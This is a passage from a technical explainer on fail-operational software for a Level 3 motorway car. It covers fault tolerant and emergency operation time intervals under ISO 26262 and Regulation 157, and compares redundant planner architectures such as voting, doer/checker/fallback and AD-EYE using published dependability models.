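1. While Level 3 is driving, the car must not leave its lane because automated steering has failed.
2. While Level 3 is driving, the car must not lose its ability to slow down and stop.
3. The car must have a valid path to follow until the user has taken over or the car has reached a safe state.

The third goal is mostly a matter of software. From the three goals, the engineers could write these software requirements, with two times still to fill in:

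- **Switchover.** If the planner stops delivering valid paths, another source must supply valid paths to the steering and brakes within a time T₁.
- **Endurance.** From then on, the remaining software must keep the car in its lane and clear of traffic ahead for at least a time T₂, without using anything from the failed planner.
- **Handover and stop.** The remaining software must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects the failure. If the user has not taken over, it must start the minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds later and brake to a standstill, aiming not to exceed 4 m/s².

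The phrase "stops delivering valid paths" in the first requirement covers both a planner that sends nothing and one that keeps sending wrong paths. If the engineers had written "if the planner crashes", a planner that was still running but steering the car into the barrier would not have triggered the requirement.

### Which capabilities the car may lose

Under the requirements above, the remaining software does not have to do everything the planner did. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), an industry paper from eleven companies including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, draws this distinction more generally. It divides an automated car's capabilities into two groups. After a failure, the car may lose the fail-safe capabilities (FS_1 to FS_7) but must keep the fail-degraded capabilities (FD_1 to FD_6), though with reduced performance.

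The fail-safe group contains most of what people mean by automated driving, which is surprising at first sight. It includes locating the car, perceiving nearby objects, predicting what they will do, creating a collision-free and lawful driving plan, and executing that plan. It also includes communicating with other road users and detecting when the system falls short of its nominal performance.

The car may lose all this only because the second group covers for it:

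| Capability that must persist | In the motorway car |
|---|---|
| FD_1: keep the car controllable for its operator | The user can still take over |
| FD_2: detect when degraded performance is not available | The car knows if its backup planner is broken |
| FD_3: ensure safe mode transitions and awareness | The switch to the backup is safe, and the user knows about it |
| FD_4: react to failures by degrading | The car switches when the planner crashes |
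| FD_5: reduce performance for the degraded mode | The car slows down and stops changing lanes |
| FD_6: perform the degraded mode within reduced limits | The backup holds the lane and brakes |

FD_2 is easy to overlook. A backup planner may sit unused for years, and the car must detect a fault in the backup before the main planner crashes. Otherwise, the dual-point failure that Mudunuri and Jayakumar worry about becomes quite likely.

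The reason for FD_5 is stopping distance. Suppose the backup can detect obstacles only 100 metres ahead because it uses fewer sensors. To stop within that distance when braking at 4 m/s², ignoring reaction time, the car can travel at no more than √(2 × 4 × 100) = 28 m/s, or 102 km/h. A car travelling at 130 km/h therefore has to slow down early, which Regulation 157 allows while the transition demand is running.

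The two groups describe capabilities, so a single part may serve both. Wood and colleagues assign the same actuating elements to executing the normal plan (FS_5) and to performing the degraded mode (FD_6). A steering motor that does both has to meet the stricter requirement, and so do monitors, which appear under both FS_7 and FD_2. Listing monitors under FS_7 does not justify putting the watchdog on the planner's computer, where one failure could disable both. Presumably the loss of a monitor should count as a failure to which the car reacts under FD_4.

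The paper is intended as a contribution to later standards and explicitly not as a minimum guideline, so a carmaker cannot prove anything by citing it. It is more useful as a checklist. Without FD_2, for instance, the three software requirements for the motorway car would be incomplete, and the engineers would need a fourth to test the backup while the main planner is still working.

Schönemann divides planning more finely into five tasks: choosing a mission, choosing a route, assigning lanes, planning manoeuvres and planning the trajectory. The car could lose the first two without danger, since it doesn't need a route if it is about to stop. It needs only trajectory planning to stop in its own lane, but it also needs lane assignment and manoeuvre planning to stop on the hard shoulder.

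Sources also differ on which system performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares several of them. ISO 21448 does not specify a system, ISO/TR 4804 assigns the manoeuvre to the automated driving system, and another author uses a separate system. This choice determines which system must meet the endurance requirement. Much of the automated driving system must survive the fault if it has to stop the car itself, but if a small separate system does this, everything else can be allowed to fail.

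### The fault tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 calls the first time limit the fault tolerant time interval, or FTTI. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes the 2018 definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electronic system to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism activates. If several hazardous events are possible, the FTTI is the shortest of their times.

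The safety mechanism has to fit inside this interval. ISO 26262 divides its work into two parts:

- The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection.
- The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system reaches either a safe state or emergency operation.

Together they make up the fault handling time interval, so the condition is

detection time + reaction time < FTTI

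The motorway car cannot stop within a second, so its reaction ends when the backup has taken over and emergency operation begins. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) defines the FTTI more loosely, as the time after which a failure becomes critical, and requires the system to complete its transition to a safe state by then. No Level 3 car at motorway speed could meet that requirement if "safe state" meant standstill.

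The definition is easier to understand than to apply. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. Five years later, *Process Improvements* found that engineers could record when a fault occurs but relied on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

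Loss of braking shows how much this judgement can matter. Suppose the car is again 65 metres behind another, and its brakes fail at the moment the other car starts braking at 4 m/s². An engineer could choose any of these as the end of the interval:

- The collision, after 5.7 seconds.
- The last moment at which full braking at 8 m/s² would still prevent the collision, after about 4.0 seconds.
- The last moment at which braking at 4 m/s² would still prevent it, after 1.8 seconds.

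If the collision is treated as the hazardous event, the backup has 5.6 seconds to take over, but by then it would be useless. The other two times depend on how hard the backup can brake, and one that brakes more gently has to take over sooner. A cautious engineer would use 1.8 seconds, unless the backup can reliably brake at full strength.

The start of the interval is also harder to identify for software than for a broken wire, which fails at a definite moment. If the planner's code has been missing a check for two years, a literal reading would start the interval two years ago. The only sensible approach is to start it when the planner crashes or sends its first wrong path, because that is when the driving system as a whole develops a fault.

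A fixed interval also doesn't account for current traffic. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes an architecture for automated driving that uses a measure called the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can keep following its current path before it must begin an emergency response. The car constantly recalculates this time from its predictions of risk, assuming that the response will use the car's full braking and steering capacity.

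A car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary object 150 metres ahead must start braking within 1.9 seconds if it can only brake, at 8 m/s². If it can also swerve three metres sideways at 5 m/s², it has about 3.1 seconds before it must act. On an empty road, the time could be much longer. Knowing the time available would help the car decide how urgently to act, but calculating it requires working sensors and predictions. Engineers therefore still have to set T₁ in advance, for a situation that leaves little time.

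### How quickly the backup must take over

A steering failure becomes dangerous sooner than a braking failure. Suppose a failure causes a lateral acceleration error of 1 m/s², meaning the car accelerates sideways by that much more than it should. After t seconds, the car is ½ × 1 × t² metres off its proper path, which is 0.13 metres after half a second and 0.5 metres after one second. The example car has a little over 0.9 metres of room on each side, so a switchover time of one second looks acceptable.

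It isn't, because the car is by then also moving sideways at 1 m/s. The backup has to stop this movement, and the car keeps drifting while it does. If the backup corrects with 1 m/s² in the other direction, the drift doubles:

| Backup takes over after | Drift by then | Sideways speed | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.03 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.06 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.13 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.00 m |
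| 1.5 s | 1.13 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.25 m |

With a switchover after one second, the car crosses the lane marking after the backup has already taken over. In general the total drift is

½ a t² (1 + a / b)

where a is the error and b the strength of the correction. On the 1,000-metre bend from the earlier example, a car whose wheels have straightened has an error of 1.3 m/s². Leaving the lane takes 1.2 seconds if nobody intervenes, but with a correction of 1 m/s² the backup has to take over within about 0.8 seconds to prevent it. If the car was already 0.3 metres off centre, the limit falls to about 0.65 seconds.

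A T₁ of 0.5 seconds therefore seems reasonable for this car. The engineers might allow 0.2 seconds for detection and 0.3 seconds for the reaction. The calculation ignores the steering's response time, which uses up some of the remaining margin.

If the planner fails silently and stops sending paths, the car can keep following the last one, and the error stays small for a second or two. This is one reason to prefer silent failures. If the planner sends wrong paths instead, the car starts to drift immediately. The 0.5 seconds then has to include the time needed to recognise that a path is wrong, which usually takes longer than noticing that none has arrived.

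*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* assigns each safety goal a specification, an integrity level and a fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). It requires the arbitration logic, which decides which channel drives, to choose the correct channel at ASIL D. Every possible sequence of steps in the switchover must also fit within the FTTI. An average of 0.5 seconds would not be enough if a rare sequence took two seconds and exceeded the interval.

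### How long the remaining software must drive

Once the backup has taken over, the car is in emergency operation. If the user does not respond, the shortest wait that Regulation 157 permits covers 361 metres at a constant 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s. Braking comfortably at 2 m/s² then takes

36.1 / 2 = 18 s, over a distance of 36.1² / (2 × 2) = 326 m

The remaining software therefore has to drive for about 28 seconds and 690 metres. This is the T₂ of the endurance requirement, and it depends a great deal on speed and braking:

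| Speed | 10 s wait | With braking at 2 m/s² | With braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 18 s, 236 m | 14 s, 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 23 s, 438 m | 17 s, 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 28 s, 687 m | 19 s, 524 m |

The lower two speeds are the limits of the BMW and Mercedes systems that were on sale until 2026. Raising the speed from 60 to 130 km/h adds 10 seconds to the gentler stop but nearly triples the distance.

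Because the car travels so far before it stops, a stopping path stored before the software crash cannot replace a second planner, even if the main planner updates that path many times a second. Long-range sensors cover perhaps 200 or 300 metres of road, so at the time of the crash the car cannot detect what lies 690 metres ahead. Other drivers will also change lanes and brake during the half minute that follows. The backup has to detect these changes and respond to them, so some sensors and some perception software must stay available too.

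The shortcut is more plausible for a severe failure. Braking immediately at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, a distance that could have been within sensor range when the path was planned. However, the stored path would still not account for a car that cut in a second later.

A carmaker can reduce T₂ by slowing the car during the wait. If the car slows evenly from 130 to 80 km/h over the 10 seconds and then brakes at 2 m/s², it stops after 21 seconds and 415 metres. Slowing down also helps a backup with a shorter view. However, other traffic has to deal with a car that is slowing for no visible reason, and a user who does take over finds the car at an unexpected speed.

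Under Regulation 157, similar arithmetic applies to events known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit where the route ends. The car must issue the transition demand early enough to stop before the exit if the user ignores it. With gentle braking, that means at least 690 metres before the exit.

### Who sets the EOTTI, and on what evidence

Emergency operation lasts for the 28 seconds. ISO 26262 uses a separate quantity, the emergency operation tolerance time interval (EOTTI), for how long the system can stay in emergency operation without unreasonable risk. A design is acceptable only if the EOTTI is at least as long as the car actually has to keep driving.

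The carmaker sets the emergency operation tolerance time interval (EOTTI) as part of the safety concept for the whole system. A supplier of the backup planner can hardly set it, because it depends on the road, the speed and the rest of the car. Regulation 157 requires a 10-second wait, which sets a minimum for the driving time and therefore for the EOTTI, but it sets no maximum. If the carmaker's analysis shows that the backup is safe for only 15 seconds, the carmaker has to improve the backup, lower the system's top speed or persuade the technical service that the failure is severe.

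The evidence has to cover at least three things that can go wrong during emergency operation.

The backup computer's hardware may also break, but engineers can calculate this risk, and it matters little. If the computer fails at random once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during a particular 28 seconds is about 1 in 13 million. Over a full hour of emergency operation, the chance would still be only about 1 in 100,000.

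Traffic may create a situation that the backup cannot handle, and this probably limits the time much more. Suppose the backup can hold the lane and brake but cannot swerve, and that a car on a motorway needs to swerve once in 100 hours. The chance of needing to swerve during 28 seconds is about 1 in 13,000, a thousand times the figure for the hardware. If the main planner crashes once in 1,000 hours, the car will need to swerve while the backup is driving about once in 13 million hours of Level 3 driving. These figures are invented, but a carmaker could estimate the real ones from recorded driving and simulation. Doubling the EOTTI roughly doubles the risk.

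The backup's software may also fail, and the evidence about this risk is the weakest. If the backup shares the main planner's fault, it will fail at the same junction, whatever the permitted time. If it has a different fault, nobody can say how likely that fault is to cause a failure within 28 seconds. A carmaker can test the backup for thousands of hours in normal traffic, but the traffic just after a planner crash might not be normal, because whatever made the planner fail is probably still there.

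The calculation is precise only for hardware failure, which is the smallest risk. An EOTTI based on hardware failure rates alone would be many minutes or hours long, and would be very little help in judging whether the car can safely drive on. ISO 26262 does not prescribe which evidence to use, so a reviewer should ask what assumptions about traffic and the software were used to calculate the EOTTI.

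### Why the hard shoulder takes longer

All the times so far assume that the car stops in its own lane. If it is to reach the hard shoulder instead, emergency operation lasts longer. Suppose the car is in the middle lane of three when its planner crashes:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the user at 130 km/h | 10 s | 361 m |
| Slow to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² | 7 s | 203 m |
| Change lanes twice, 8 s each | 16 s | 356 m |
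| Brake to a standstill on the shoulder | 11 s | 123 m |
| Total | 44 s | 1,043 m |

The eight seconds for each lane change include three for indicating, about four for moving sideways within Regulation 157's lateral acceleration target of 1 m/s², and one to spare. Dense traffic could make a lane change take much longer. If the shoulder is interrupted and the next usable stretch begins 500 metres further on, the total rises to about 67 seconds.

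The car also needs more functions to change lanes, because it has to see what is coming from behind. When it detects nothing there, Regulation 157 requires it to assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its sensors, at up to 160 km/h in a normal lane. Under the regulation's rule for lane changes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, a car moving to a slower lane at 130 km/h needs roughly 31 metres of clear view behind it. Slowing down makes it easier for the backup to handle what is ahead, but at 80 km/h the car needs about 87 metres of clear view behind it, because the assumed vehicle is closing much faster.

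Stopping in the lane keeps the EOTTI short only if the stopped car is in a safe state, because emergency operation lasts until the car reaches one. Stolte and colleagues point out that a stopped car is not necessarily in a safe state. If it isn't, emergency operation continues after the car has stopped, perhaps for many minutes until help arrives. Sixteen more seconds of degraded driving to get across two lanes would often be less risky than stopping in the lane, provided that the backup can change lanes competently.

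Regulators are moving in the same direction. Regulation 157 already allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre. It doesn't require them to keep this ability after every failure, and it accepts a stop in the lane when the car can do no better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new mandatory standard applies to new types of car from July 2027. It requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and to aim for the roadside, stopping in the lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that SAE has proposed guidance for the new UN rules under which systems would have to aim for a safe place to stop, whether or not they have a fallback user.

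If the motorway car's backup only has to stop in the lane, a T₂ of 28 seconds and forward sensors are enough. Reaching the shoulder requires a T₂ of at least 44 seconds, more likely a minute or more, and the side and rear sensors must also keep working after the fault.

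## Choosing a redundant software architecture

After a planner failure, the motorway car needs another source of valid paths within about half a second, and that source has to keep working for at least 28 seconds. Several software layouts, or architectures, could provide this. They differ in how many programs can produce a path, whether anything checks the paths, and how the car selects one. A channel is a chain of software and hardware that can produce driving commands by itself.

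A working group of The Autonomous, an industry network that the supplier TTTech Auto started, surveyed the published designs in a late-2023 report. It sorted them into monolithic designs, with one channel; symmetric designs, with several equal channels; and asymmetric designs, whose channels have different jobs. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), a preview of a conference talk about the report, the group rated the designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended function. The designs it found most suitable combine a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that tests the doer's output, and a fallback that takes over when the output fails.

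Those ratings were qualitative. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, put numbers on four designs from the group's set. To see where their results come from, it helps to follow the planner failure through each design in three versions:

- **Silent failure.** The planner crashes at the junction and sends nothing.
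- **Erratic failure.** The planner keeps sending paths, but they lead into the barrier.
- **Wrong verdict.** Whatever checks the paths makes a mistake. It either accepts the path into the barrier or rejects a good one.

### One channel with a monitor

The cheapest design has one planner and a monitor, a small program that checks the planner's output. If the planner crashes, the monitor detects the missing paths within a fraction of a second. The monitor can also catch the planner steering towards a barrier. In both cases the car has no second planner to switch to. It can restart the planner, which may take too long, or follow a stopping path stored before the failure.

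The monitor can put a healthy car in the same position by rejecting a good path, or let the car hit the barrier by accepting a bad one.

Drago and colleagues consider single-channel designs rarely acceptable at Level 4, because one failure can disable the whole system, and they do not model them. These designs are hardly better at Level 3, at least at 130 km/h, because a monitor cannot drive the car during the 10 seconds it waits for the user to take over.

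### Three channels with voting

Triple modular redundancy is much older than automated driving; an IBM journal article discussed it for computers in 1962. Three channels each do the whole driving task, from reading the sensors to setting the steering angle. A voter compares their outputs and passes on a path that at least two share. In the version Drago and colleagues model, each channel runs different software, so one coding mistake is less likely to affect all three. Two correct channels will therefore seldom produce identical paths, so the voter has to count similar paths as agreeing.

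| Output of the three channels | What the car follows |
|---|---|
| At least two similar paths | One of the similar paths |
| Three different paths | The stored stop |
| Two different paths, one channel silent | The stored stop |
| One path, two channels silent | That path |
| Nothing | The stored stop |

Voting among three planners is attractive because the car keeps driving without interruption if one planner crashes or steers towards a barrier. In either case, the car follows the two planners that still agree.

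This design has no separate checker, so it selects a wrong path when two planners fail in the same way and their shared path outvotes the good one. A voter could also break down, so the design has two identical voters, each simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

The fourth row of the table shows the weak point. When two channels have gone silent, the voters pass on whatever the last one produces, and nothing blocks its output if it then becomes erratic.

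### A main channel, a checker and a fallback

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed an asymmetric design. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, a supplier's page, lists its four subsystems as a primary driving system, a monitoring system, a fallback system and a decision system. A patent by Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues, including Kopetz, describes the underlying principle. Different versions of the complex software run in separate fault containment units, which are built so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. Simple software on fault-tolerant hardware then selects the result that goes to the steering and brakes. Showing that a selector of a few hundred lines is free of faults is a realistic aim, whereas nobody can show this for a motorway planner.

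Drago and colleagues call this design channel-wise. In their model, the main channel is a Level 2 system, and the checker and fallback monitor and intervene in place of a driver. The checker has its own model of the surroundings and tests the paths from both the main channel and the fallback. It also compares what each channel sent with what the selector received, to catch a channel that sends different data to different recipients. The fallback continuously plans a way to stop.

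If the main planner crashes or the checker detects that it is steering towards the barrier, the selector switches to the fallback, which brings the car to a stop. The same happens if the checker wrongly rejects a good path, so a false alarm ends the journey but should not hurt anybody. If the checker accepts the path into the barrier, the selector does not switch and the car follows that path.

If the checker goes silent, the selector has paths from two channels that may both be healthy, but no check result for either. In the model, the car then uses the stored stop. If the fallback channel fails, the main channel stops the car immediately instead of driving on without a backup.

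The layer-wise version, which comes from a patent by Wagner, Ray, Kane and Koopman, gives each driving channel its own checker. The main planner and its checker form one layer, and the fallback and its checker form another. A crash, a false alarm, a bad path that the checker detects and a bad path that it accepts each have the same result as in Kopetz's design. But if the main planner's checker goes silent, the car can switch to the fallback layer, whose checker still works. And if the fallback layer fails, the main layer keeps driving normally.

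### AD-EYE and its permissive envelope

AD-EYE comes from the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. Channel 1 does the normal driving. In channel 2, part 2a supervises channel 1, and a separate part, 2b, can stop the car. Part 2a uses vehicle diagnostics and a simplified view of the surroundings to continuously work out a "permissive envelope", the limits within which channel 1 may drive. On the motorway, these might be a top speed, a minimum gap to the car ahead and a minimum distance from the barrier.

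If the planner in channel 1 crashes, or its path breaks the limits, 2b takes over and stops the car on paths that engineers have validated beforehand. If the limits are too tight, a healthy planner's path can break them, and 2b stops the car unnecessarily. If they are too loose, they allow the path into the barrier. If 2a goes silent, there are no limits and the car uses the stored stop.

Nothing checks the paths from 2b, so if 2b becomes erratic, the fault can go unnoticed for months. If channel 1 then crashes, the selector will switch to a fallback that could steer the car into a barrier.

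Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe a closely related design from the same institute, for Level 3 and above, in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They want the supervising channel to be simpler than the main one, deterministic, and based on physical models rather than learned behaviour, so that engineers can more easily show that it is safe. They also want the channels to be coherent, so that the supervisor takes over when it has to and only then. This is difficult because a supervisor with a less detailed view of the road will sometimes reject a sound manoeuvre that the main channel chose using better sensors.

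### The stored stop

All four modelled designs have the same last resort, which Drago and colleagues call a pre-buffered minimal risk manoeuvre. While everything works, the software computes a stopping path along with the normal one, and a simple controller near the steering and brakes could store the latest stopping path. If no usable command arrives, the car follows the stored path to a standstill without any new planning.

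The weakness of following a stored path is that the car is driving on old information. Small errors also grow over the 163 metres the car needs to stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s². If its heading is off by half a degree when braking begins and nothing corrects it, the car ends up 1.4 metres to the side, more than the 0.9 metres it has to spare. At 60 km/h the same braking takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres, so a stored stop is much more credible in a traffic jam.

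Which program computed the stored path also matters, because a planner that has been erratic for half a second may already have overwritten a good stopping path with a bad one. The controller should therefore accept only paths that have passed a check.

Drago and colleagues assume that the stored stop succeeds 85 per cent of the time, and they also try 75 and 95 per cent. A last resort that fails about one time in seven is acceptable only if the car rarely needs it. The designs differ a good deal in how often they need it.

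### What Drago and colleagues modelled

The study compares the designs for a Level 4 motorway pilot. It models each design as a stochastic activity network, a diagram in which random events move the system between states. The system can be working, safely stopped, or in an unsafe state, meaning a loss of control or another hazardous outcome. A program computes how likely each state is after a given number of hours.

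The main inputs are these:

| Input | Main value | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of complex parts (planners, checkers, fallbacks) | 10⁻⁵ per hour | none |
| Failure rate of simple parts (voters, selectors) | 10⁻⁶ per hour | none |
| Share of complex-part failures that are independent | 87.5% | 80%, 95% |
| Share of failed complex parts that turn erratic | 30% | 10%, 50% |
| Success of the stored stop | 85% | 75%, 95% |
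| Rate at which correct channels disagree (voting only) | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour | none |

They evaluated the models at 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 hours, and also in the limit of unlimited time, when every system has ended up either stopped or unsafe. The designs rank quite differently depending on the measure:

| Architecture | Avoiding the unsafe state over the modelled hours | Still driving | Ending in a safe state, given unlimited time |
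|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | 1st | 3rd | 4th to 6th |
| Channel-wise | 2nd | 5th | 2nd |
| Voting, low disagreement | 3rd | 1st or 2nd | 4th to 6th |
| AD-EYE | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Voting, medium disagreement | 5th | 1st or 2nd | 4th to 6th |
| Voting, high disagreement | 6th | 6th | 3rd |

Voting with low disagreement starts out ahead of the channel-wise design on safety and falls behind as the hours add up.

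The layer-wise design is the safest over the modelled hours but near the bottom given unlimited time because the two columns count different things. As an invented example, if 3 of 100 layer-wise systems have ended after some years, one of them unsafely, and 10 of 100 AD-EYE systems have ended, two of them unsafely, the layer-wise design has fewer unsafe outcomes so far (1 against 2), but a larger share of its endings are unsafe (a third against a fifth).

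For a private car, the first column matters more. At an average of 100 km/h, 5,000 hours is 500,000 kilometres of automated driving, more than most cars will ever do, and 35,000 hours is four years of non-stop driving. Being able to run indefinitely without a garage visit is therefore mainly of theoretical interest.

### Why driving on can be less safe

A design that keeps running after a failure has less protection against the next one. With three voting channels, two healthy planners outvote an erratic one, so it does no harm. After one channel has gone silent, an erratic planner leaves two conflicting paths, and the car needs the stored stop. After two have gone silent, an erratic planner in the remaining channel controls the car. With the study's inputs, the last remaining channel turns erratic about 3 times per million hours, and each time the result is unsafe.

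The layer-wise design has a milder form of the problem. It can keep driving after its fallback layer fails, so a later crash of the main planner leaves only the stored stop. The channel-wise design avoids this by stopping the car at the first failure, while a healthy channel can still steer. Stopping this early explains both its steady safety curve and its poor score for continued driving.

The effect grows with the share of failures that are erratic. When Drago and colleagues raised that share from 10 to 50 per cent, the layer-wise and voting designs ended in an unsafe state more often, with the clearest increase in the layer-wise design. Results for the channel-wise design and AD-EYE barely changed.

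Surprisingly, those two designs also ran longer when more failures were erratic. In both, the car stops immediately if the checker goes silent, whereas some erratic failures lead to a slower, controlled stop. In AD-EYE, an erratic fallback may also go unnoticed, so the car keeps driving. This lengthens the design's lifetime in the model but is hardly an improvement.

### When correct channels disagree

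Voting can also fail when all three planners are working correctly. Suppose a lorry has dropped a box in the middle lane. One planner steers around it on the left, another steers right, and the third brakes behind it. Each plan is safe, but no two are similar, so the voters forward none of them and the car performs an emergency stop stored in memory.

Three copies of one planner would nearly always agree, but a junction that made one fail would make the others fail too. Two diverse channels can disagree, and Törngren and colleagues point out that such conflicts are difficult to resolve. In 2018 they found little detail in General Motors' and Waymo's safety reports on how those companies' cars resolve them.

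The study's inputs show how much the disagreement rate matters. If every disagreement ends in a stored stop that fails 15 per cent of the time, then over 5,000 hours:

| Disagreements per hour | Cars that have had one | Cars with an unsafe outcome from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 39% | 5.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 0.07% |

At the highest rate, the channels disagree ten times as often as any single channel fails, so the redundancy does more harm than good.

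Engineers can reduce disagreement by increasing the distance at which the voters still count two paths as similar. If that distance is too wide, such as one metre, the voters may count a path that leaves the lane as agreeing with one that stays in it. Engineers could also make the channels exchange information so that all three choose the same side of the box, but this would make the channels less independent.

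The three rates in the study are assumptions, and nobody seems to know which is realistic. Voting's ranking depends more on this rate than any other design's ranking depends on a single input.

### How much weight the study can bear

Drago and colleagues present their results as comparisons rather than predictions, which is the right way to read them because the input values are preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with the working group of The Autonomous, and nobody has validated the models against a real system. A planner that crashes once in 1,000 hours, like the one in the motorway example, would fail a hundred times as often as the modelled one. Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, which owns the patent by Poledna and colleagues, but the results do not obviously favour the company, since Kopetz's design scores badly on continued driving.

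The models leave out several things that matter for software. They assume that faults are detected instantly, so they ignore the time a car could spend driving towards the barrier before the checker detects a fault. They also assume that a crashed planner never restarts and that no garage repairs the car. Failure rates stay constant, which suits random hardware faults better than software faults.

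The assumption of equal failure rates may distort the comparison most. The study assigns the same rate, 10⁻⁵ per hour, to a full motorway planner and to a simple fallback that only has to stop the car, because no data exist to justify different rates. But the main reason to build a simple fallback is that it should fail less often. The models leave out this main advantage of the asymmetric designs, which might do better against voting in a real car than the ranking suggests.

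Changing the share of independent failures did not alter the designs' ranking by running time and hardly affected the split between safe and unsafe endings. The success rate of the stored stop did affect that split, most of all for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which use it most. Anyone who chooses one of those two designs should work to make the stored stop reliable.

### What changes at Level 3

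A Level 3 car needs its redundancy for a much shorter time because a person can take over. *The Safe State* (2015), a talk by the software supplier Elektrobit, estimates roughly 7 to 15 seconds of further driving for Level 3 and several minutes for higher levels. The 28 seconds calculated for the motorway car is longer because it includes a gentle stop for a user who never responds.

Regulation 157 also removes much of the advantage of voting. A Level 3 car has to issue a transition demand as soon as it detects a failure, so it may not keep driving itself for months on two of its three channels. For the same reason, a layer-wise car could not continue as normal after losing its fallback. If the carmaker keeps the system off until a garage has repaired the fault, detected failures have no time to accumulate. Undetected failures remain dangerous, because an erratic fallback or a checker that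 accepts everything can remain undetected through any number of handovers.

A stored stop is harder to justify at Level 3 because it starts braking immediately, which the regulation allows only after a severe failure. In Drago and colleagues' models of Kopetz's design and AD-EYE, a silent checker triggers this stop, even though it is only a single failure. A Level 3 version of either design would probably need a different response to a silent checker.

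The simplest option is to let the main planner keep driving unchecked while the user takes over. With the study's inputs, a healthy planner has about a 1 in 43 million chance of turning erratic within 28 seconds, whereas the stored stop fails 15 times in 100. This comparison assumes that whatever disabled the checker did not also damage the planner. If one checker failure in eight also hit the planner, and three in ten of those made it erratic, the risk would rise to about 4 per cent, still below the stored stop's 15 per cent.

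The layer-wise design is a cleaner solution because its fallback has its own working checker. However, that fallback must be able to hold the lane at speed for 10 seconds before stopping the car, and hand over control smoothly if the user responds.

For the motorway car, this points to a main planner, a fallback that can drive for half a minute, and a separate checker for each. Voting between three full planners would let the car keep driving after a failure for longer than the regulation allows.

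### Cost, computing load and complexity

*Fail-operational strategies for highly integrated, automated driving systems* (Schorn, 2021) describes the choice as always a trade-off between economic requirements and the degree of redundancy and diversity. The number of parts in a design indicates little about its price. The voting, channel-wise and AD-EYE designs each have three complex parts and two simple ones, and the layer-wise design has four complex parts and two simple ones. But all three complex parts in a voting design are complete driving systems.

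As an invented example, suppose a complete channel needs 100 units of computing power, and a simple fallback and a checker need 40 each. Voting among three complete channels then needs 300 units, Kopetz's design 180 and the layer-wise design 220. A fallback that has to change lanes would need more than 40. Development costs probably differ even more, because three diverse channels require three teams that each solve the whole problem, and all three channels need maintenance for the life of the car.

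A checker needs fewer resources than a planner, but it is still complex. It needs its own perception to locate other cars and judge whether a path is safe. If it uses the main channel's perception instead, it will approve a path through a lorry that the main channel has missed. Drago and colleagues therefore class checkers as complex parts, with the same failure rate as a planner. Every added part also introduces new kinds of failure, such as a false alarm that shuts out a working planner.

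ASIL decomposition is meant to recover some of the cost by lowering the ASIL of each channel. Fraunhofer's preview lists this as a strength of the doer/checker/fallback pattern. However, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work on BMW's Level 3 system, explains that ISO 26262 allows a lower level only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. No camera, radar or lidar channel meets it, because each sometimes misses an object. The channels therefore had to keep the original level, even though a coding error in any one of them could not have changed what the car did.

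Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed. In an example by Werling and colleagues, three sensors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them, respectively. If the misses are independent and the car brakes when at least two sensors detect a pedestrian, the estimated chance of failing to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, a company would need about 100,000 stops without a failure.

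### What production cars use

BMW has published the clearest description of a redundant architecture. According to Werling and colleagues, the Personal Pilot L3 has a "comfort channel" that handles normal driving using combined data from all sensors. Separate safety checks each use only one kind of sensor. If the car fails two or more of these checks, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles the doer/checker/fallback pattern.

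The design also uses voting, but on a yes-or-no question. Three planners may produce three different good plans for handling a box in the road, but three checks of whether the gap ahead is too short should agree. One faulty check can neither trigger the fallback nor prevent it. The design therefore avoids most of the disagreement problem and protects against a wrong result better than a single checker does.

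The short account of the production architecture does not specify whether the car computes the fallback trajectory when it is needed or stores it in advance, nor what happens if the comfort channel stops sending data. Either trajectory method could work at the system's top speed of 60 km/h, but it would be risky to assume that the same design suits 130 km/h.

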